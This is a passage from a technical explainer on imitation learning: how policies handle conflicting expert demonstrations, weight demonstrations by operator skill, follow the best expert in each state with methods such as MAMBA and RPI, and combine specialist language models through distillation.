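One remedy is to divide the steering angles into ranges and predict a probability for each. The policy can then give nearly 50% each to left and right, and almost nothing to straight ahead. This is harder for a robot arm, because seven joints with ten ranges each produce ten million combinations.

A *latent-variable policy* has an extra input, called a code. During training, a second network takes the expert's action as input and outputs the code, so the code can record "left" or "right". After training, the policy draws a code at random and steers to the matching side. A penalty with weight β keeps the codes used in training close to the distribution from which the policy later draws them.

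Datres and colleagues prove that this penalty can bring the averaging back. To separate K equally common choices, the code must carry at least log K units of information (one bit for left and right), but the maximum it can carry is proportional to 1/β. The policy therefore can't distinguish left from right if β is too large, but reducing β too far may leave the codes drawn in use unlike the ones the network learned to decode.

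In a diffusion policy, similar random noise usually leads to similar actions, so some noise values between those for "left" and "right" produce an angle in the middle. Suppose the policy draws a number u from a standard bell curve and steers L × u degrees, up to a limit of 10 degrees on either side. A larger L makes the change from left to right more abrupt. If the car hits the box whenever it steers within 5 degrees of straight ahead, it does so 38% of the time with L = 10 and 4% of the time with L = 100. A policy needs abrupt transitions to keep separate choices apart, so training methods that enforce smoothness tend to lose some of the choices.

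The policy must also stick to the side it picks. If it chooses again at every step, it may turn left, then right, and still hit the box. Action chunking helps because the policy chooses several steps at once. In *Diffusion-2BC* (2026), a basic diffusion policy for driving could represent both left and right turns but was sometimes inconsistent in complex city driving without a set route. The paper proposes also training the network to predict a single action, then dropping this extra output when the car drives.

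When experts disagree, a learner averages their actions only if it cannot tell the situations apart. In a simple simulated task from *Hetero-Associative Visuomotor Memory* (2026), scripted operators carried an object past a wall. Blending the actions from several similar recorded states raised success by about 11 points when the operators all passed on the same side, and by 9 when they used both sides. Once the robot is on one side of the wall, it can tell from its position which path to continue.

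Datres and colleagues found little real disagreement in standard simulated robot benchmarks, where policies that give a single answer remained competitive. Diffusion policies can represent several answers, but according to *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (2026), they often settle on one action per observation. This avoids the box but leaves little variety for later RL to explore.

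### One skilled operator or six

Differences in skill are a separate problem. *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021) compared 200 demonstrations from one experienced operator with 300 from six operators of mixed skill, all of whom controlled simulated robot arms remotely. The table shows success rates for plain cloning and for cloning with a network that remembers recent observations.

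| Task | Plain, one operator | Plain, six operators | Memory, one operator | Memory, six operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Move a can to another bin | 95.3% | 86.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a square nut on a rod | 78.7% | 52.7% | 84.0% | 78.0% |
| Pass a hammer between two arms | 17.3% | 11.3% | 71.3% | 65.3% |

On the two hardest tasks, both kinds of policy did worse with six operators, despite having 50% more demonstrations. Mandlekar and colleagues then split the six operators into three pairs by skill, with 100 demonstrations from each pair. These are the results for the square nut:

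| Demonstrations | Plain cloning | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Least experienced pair | 22.0% | 39.3% |
| Adequate pair | 27.3% | 45.3% |
| Best pair | 58.7% | 66.0% |
| Best and least experienced pairs | 46.7% | 73.3% |
| Best and adequate pairs | 56.7% | 74.0% |

Adding the least experienced pair's demonstrations to the best pair's lowered plain cloning's success rate by 12 points but raised the success rate of the policy with memory by 7. The last few observations may show whether the robot is following a slow, hesitant demonstration or a confident one, so a policy with memory does not have to average the two. Memory helped here, although policies in earlier sections picked up misleading cues from past observations.

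Using rewards to separate good actions from bad ones worked less well than plain cloning on the six operators' recordings of the square nut. Mandlekar and colleagues tried BCQ and CQL, two *offline RL* methods that learn from recorded actions and rewards without any practice. BCQ succeeded in 14% of attempts and CQL in under 1%, compared with 52.7% for cloning. BCQ did beat cloning at lifting the cube when the recordings came from partly trained RL policies (91% against 65%), so it had particular trouble with human data.

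*Hetero-Associative Visuomotor Memory* suggests that differences in experts' skill can do more harm than differences in the paths they take. With 270 demonstrations, using six scripted operators of mixed skill lowered success by 38 to 49 points compared with using a single operator. Neither experiment changed the environment after training, so a varied group might still better prepare a policy for such changes.

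### Coverage and style

A second demonstrator can add *coverage* by visiting states the first never reached, or a difference in *style* by acting differently in the same states. For example, a driver who starts in another lane mostly adds coverage. A driver who passes the box on the other side steers differently from the first driver at the point where their paths split, then adds some coverage afterwards.

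In *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied several kinds of variety in training data. They pretrained a robot model, GO-1, on three equal-sized subsets of a million recordings, then fine-tuned it on four real tasks, such as pouring water and making a sandwich. The average score, out of 1, was 0.33 when the subset had few scenes, 0.36 when it had few skills and 0.46 when it was a sample of the whole collection.

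The variety of scenes mattered most when the test conditions changed. With new objects and surroundings, the model trained on few scenes scored 0.13 lower than the one trained on everything, and the model trained on few skills scored 0.08 lower. With visual distractions, the differences were 0.13 and 0.09. The few-skill selection contained more examples of the skills the tests required, but this did not make up for the lost variety.

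Differences between operators could be harmful, especially differences in speed. GO-1 predicts a fixed number of movements at once. If two people move the robot's hand along the same path at different speeds, the same image comes with two targets, one further along the path than the other. Shi and colleagues removed this conflict in three steps:

1. A separate network learns to predict the average speed from the camera images.
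2. For each training example, the method selects a longer or shorter stretch of the recording, so that the total movement matches this average.
3. It resamples the stretch to the standard number of movements.

Averaging speeds is much safer than averaging directions, because it gives a medium speed along the same path, whereas averaging left and right leads into the box. Correcting the speeds in both pretraining and fine-tuning raised the average score from 0.46 to 0.53, the same gain as using 2.5 times the pretraining data. The method does not suit tasks such as table tennis, where speed is part of the skill. Shi and colleagues argue that different paths are worth keeping, but these experiments removed only differences in speed.

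Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Entropy*, varied the paths instead. In their simulator, a planner moved the arm to its target through a point on a circle above it, so a wider circle gave more varied paths. They measured the variety as

H_G = ln d + ln v.

Before H_G is calculated, the paths are lined up on the target and scaled to the same distance between start and end. In the formula, v is the total variance of the resulting shapes, and d is the effective number of independent ways in which the shapes differ. If all the variation follows one pattern, d is 1, and if it is spread equally over four, d is 4. H_G was 2.90 for nearly straight paths and 3.67 for a wide circle with random angles. It was only 3.00 for the same circle with a fixed angle, because a detour that every demonstration takes adds little variety.

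For a diffusion policy trained from scratch, success often rose and then fell as the paths became more varied. With more demonstrations, the best amount of variety was lower. For the pretrained model π₀.₅, success fell almost steadily as variety increased. In tests on a real arm, stacking cubes worked best with a moderate amount of variety (an H_G of about 3.3), while putting a toy in a basket and opening a drawer worked best with the least.

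Luo and colleagues attribute this to the balance between coverage and ambiguity. Varied paths help a learner trained on few states, but they mostly add conflicting directions for one that has already learned the task. These tests used the same task as training. The extra variety might be more useful if something blocked the usual path.

### Weighting demonstrations by quality

Weaker demonstrations can supply coverage that the experts lack, as long as the learner does not copy their mistakes. RAIL, a method that Yoon and Seo (2026), in *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control*, introduced, combines expert demonstrations with *supplementary* ones of unknown quality, which may come from novices or half-trained policies:

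1. A classifier learns to tell the expert's state–action pairs from the supplementary ones. Its output, d, is the estimated probability that a pair came from the expert.
2. Each pair receives the weight d/(1 − d). A pair with d = 0.8 counts four times as much as one with d = 0.5, and a pair with d = 0.2 counts a quarter as much.
3. The policy trains by cloning on all the pairs, using these weights.
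4. During use, a statistical model of the recorded states estimates how familiar each new state is. If the states stay unfamiliar for more than 20 steps, RAIL treats this as a shift.
5. The classifier and the policy then train on the robot's own recent actions, again with weights from the classifier.

There is usually much more supplementary data than expert data, which skews an ordinary classifier. With 100 times as many supplementary pairs, the classifier gives a pair that is equally typical of both groups about a 1% probability of being expert, instead of 50%. Yoon and Seo therefore model each group separately and add a training term that pulls the classifier towards the ratio between the two models.

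The experiments tested the policy on four simulated robots, with random noise added to the state. A score of 0 corresponds to random actions and 100 to the expert. The table shows results before any adaptation. CCIL learns a model of the dynamics from the expert's recordings and uses it to generate extra examples.

| Robot | Plain cloning, no noise | Plain cloning, strong noise | CCIL, strong noise | RAIL, strong noise |
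|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 95.0 | 10.5 | 53.7 | 62.2 |
| HalfCheetah | 92.4 | 6.0 | 42.4 | 49.6 |
| Walker2d | 109.3 | 1.3 | 22.7 | 48.6 |
| Ant | 92.9 | 5.6 | 21.8 | 38.7 |

Without noise, RAIL and plain cloning scored within about a point of each other. RAIL's advantage under noise depended heavily on the coverage of the supplementary data. When that data came only from fairly skilled policies, scores under strong noise were between 3 and 13. Adding data from less skilled policies improved the scores, and even recordings of random movements raised HalfCheetah's score from 33.6 to 49.6. Some of this gain may come from having more data.

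Random movements help even though a state-action pair from a state the expert never visited should have a weight close to zero. This is likely because only relative weights matter where there is no other data. If two actions in such a state have weights of 0.03 and 0.01, cloning teaches the policy to take them 75% and 25% of the time, so it favors the action that more closely resembles the expert's behavior.

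In the adaptation stage, RAIL improved more than GAIL, although both started from the same policy and classifier. Learning only after a detected shift also worked better than learning continuously and cut training time by about 54%. Yoon and Seo chose the detection threshold by comparing performance at different settings, which a developer could not do for an unknown change.

The noise created unfamiliar states but left the dynamics unchanged. Like GAIL, RAIL would probably help less on the wet road, because it favours actions that resemble the expert's.

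### Estimating skill without labels

RAIL only works if we know which demonstrations came from the expert. *Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu et al., 2026) tries to infer this from the differences between demonstrators. Suppose one person acts well 90% of the time and another 10%, and both record the same number of actions. Then 90% of the good actions come from the first person and 90% of the bad ones from the second. A classifier trained to predict who produced an action therefore also learns to separate good actions from bad ones.

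The method, LEOS-IL, begins with random guesses of each person's skill. It trains the classifier, counts how many of each person's actions now seem good, updates the guesses and repeats. This separates two groups without showing which one is good, so an expert judges five actions. The classifier's score then serves as the reward for RL and continues to improve during practice.

LEOS-IL scored 6,085 on Ant when it learned from six simulated demonstrators who acted well 10% to 90% of the time. GAIL scored 1,387 when it imitated all of these demonstrations and 5,660 when it received only the good ones. LEOS-IL still scored 5,932 when no demonstrator acted well more than 15% of the time.

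These conditions were favourable. Real people make different mistakes, but Pan and colleagues built every demonstrator from the same good policy and the same poor one. They also set the method's assumed share of good actions to match the true average. The practice and tests used the same environment as the demonstrations.

### Following the best expert in each state

If the learner can practise with a reward, it can judge experts by their results. This matters when each expert is good at something different. Suppose a trip leads through a town and then over a mountain pass, and completing it earns 1 point:

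| Driver | Gets through the town | Gets over the pass | Completes the trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 90% | 20% | 18% |
| Expert B | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| A or B at random in each part | 55% | 55% | 30% |
| A in the town, B on the pass | 90% | 90% | 81% |

Choosing the expert with the better overall record does not help, because both complete 18% of trips. Cheng, Kolobov and Agarwal (2020), in *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles*, propose a method called MAMBA that compares the experts separately in each state. Its baseline is

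V_max(s) = the largest of the experts' values V_A(s), V_B(s), …,

where an expert's value is the return to expect if that expert drives from state s to the end. In the example, V_max is 0.18 at the start of the town and 0.9 at the start of the pass. An action's advantage is its immediate reward plus the average V_max of the next state, minus V_max of the current one. If we treat each part of the trip as a single action, the advantages are:

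- In the town, driving like A: 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.18 = 0.63.
- In the town, driving like B: 0.2 × 0.9 − 0.18 = 0.
- On the pass, driving like A: 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7.
- On the pass, driving like B: 0.9 − 0.9 = 0.

The learner therefore drives like A in the town and like B on the pass. Looking one step ahead is important because the two experts have equal values at the start of the town. A learner that followed the expert with the highest value might choose B there and complete only 18% of its trips. Cheng and colleagues prove that always choosing the action with the largest advantage does at least as well as the best expert, whatever state the learner starts from. The learner can do even better by taking actions that no expert would take.

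Nobody knows the experts' values in advance, so MAMBA estimates them during practice. The learner drives until a random moment, and then a randomly chosen expert takes over and finishes the trip. MAMBA uses the rewards after the handover to train a network to predict that expert's value. The learner does not need to see the experts' actions, but the experts must be available to take over, so recordings are not enough. On simulated control tasks with weak experts, MAMBA learned considerably faster than RL without experts. Cheng and colleagues also compared it with an earlier method that imitates only the best expert.

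Choosing experts at random wastes practice on those who are weak in the current state. MAMBA also needs an expert worth following. RPI, the method in *Blending Imitation and Reinforcement Learning for Robust Policy Improvement* (2023), chooses experts more selectively and adds the learner to the set. Suppose the learner in the example improves until it has a 95% chance of crossing the pass. The baseline there becomes 0.95, so driving like B now has an advantage of −0.05. On the pass, the learner then improves on its own performance, as in ordinary RL, while it can still learn from A in the town.

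"Robust" in RPI's title means robust to poor experts, and MAMBA's theory assumes that the dynamics, rewards and starting states stay fixed. Neither method's results therefore measure robustness to changes in the environment.

The approach could help if the learner can practise in the changed environment. On a wet road, a driver used to rain would have a higher value 50 metres from the stop line than one used to dry roads, so the learner would learn to brake early. RIME doesn't have a reward it can use to choose between its experts, so it looks for a compromise between them.

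### Combining specialist language models

Language model developers now often use RL to train several specialists, then combine them into one model. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) gives two reasons for training them separately. If a model learns several subjects at once, the updates for one may work against those for another. If it learns them one after another, the result may depend on the order.

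*Multi-teacher on-policy distillation* extends the single-teacher method from the section on language models by having a specialist in each subject rate the student's answers in that subject. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes combining twelve specialists this way, in subjects such as mathematics, coding, search and safety. Each prompt goes to exactly one teacher, so the computation needed to run teachers does not grow with their number. *Motif 3* (2026) describes the same design with seven specialists, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) with two: one for reasoning and tasks that involve taking actions, and one for helpfulness, safety and conversation.

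Sending each prompt to one teacher avoids the averaging problem, because only one teacher rates each answer. But it requires a label that shows which teacher to trust. Training prompts usually come from collections with a known subject, which can serve as that label. In driving, the right teacher may depend on whether the road is wet, which a camera image may not show.

The student can also lose skills that no specialist teaches. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) reports that the developers of Nemotron 3 Ultra deal with this by using an earlier version of the student as the teacher for those skills.

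If a task's subject does not show which teacher is best, a training method can use a reward to choose. *CHORUS* (2026) trains language models to write test inputs for computer chip designs, which a simulator can score. For each task, the student produces four candidates and each of two teachers produces two. The student learns from the teacher with the best candidate, but only if that candidate scores higher than all of the student's own. This resembles RPI, since the student stops copying on tasks where it already does better. The comparison slightly favours the student, which has twice as many tries as each teacher.

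The student may not always need to practice on its own answers. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a finding that carefully tuned distillation on fixed answers matches on-policy distillation, which uses the student's own answers, and that merging the specialists' weights recovers most of the gains. *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) combines a mathematics specialist and a coding specialist by solving equations for each layer of the network, without further training. The combined model kept most of what each specialist had gained and was more accurate on average than either. Using the student's own answers did not improve this method.
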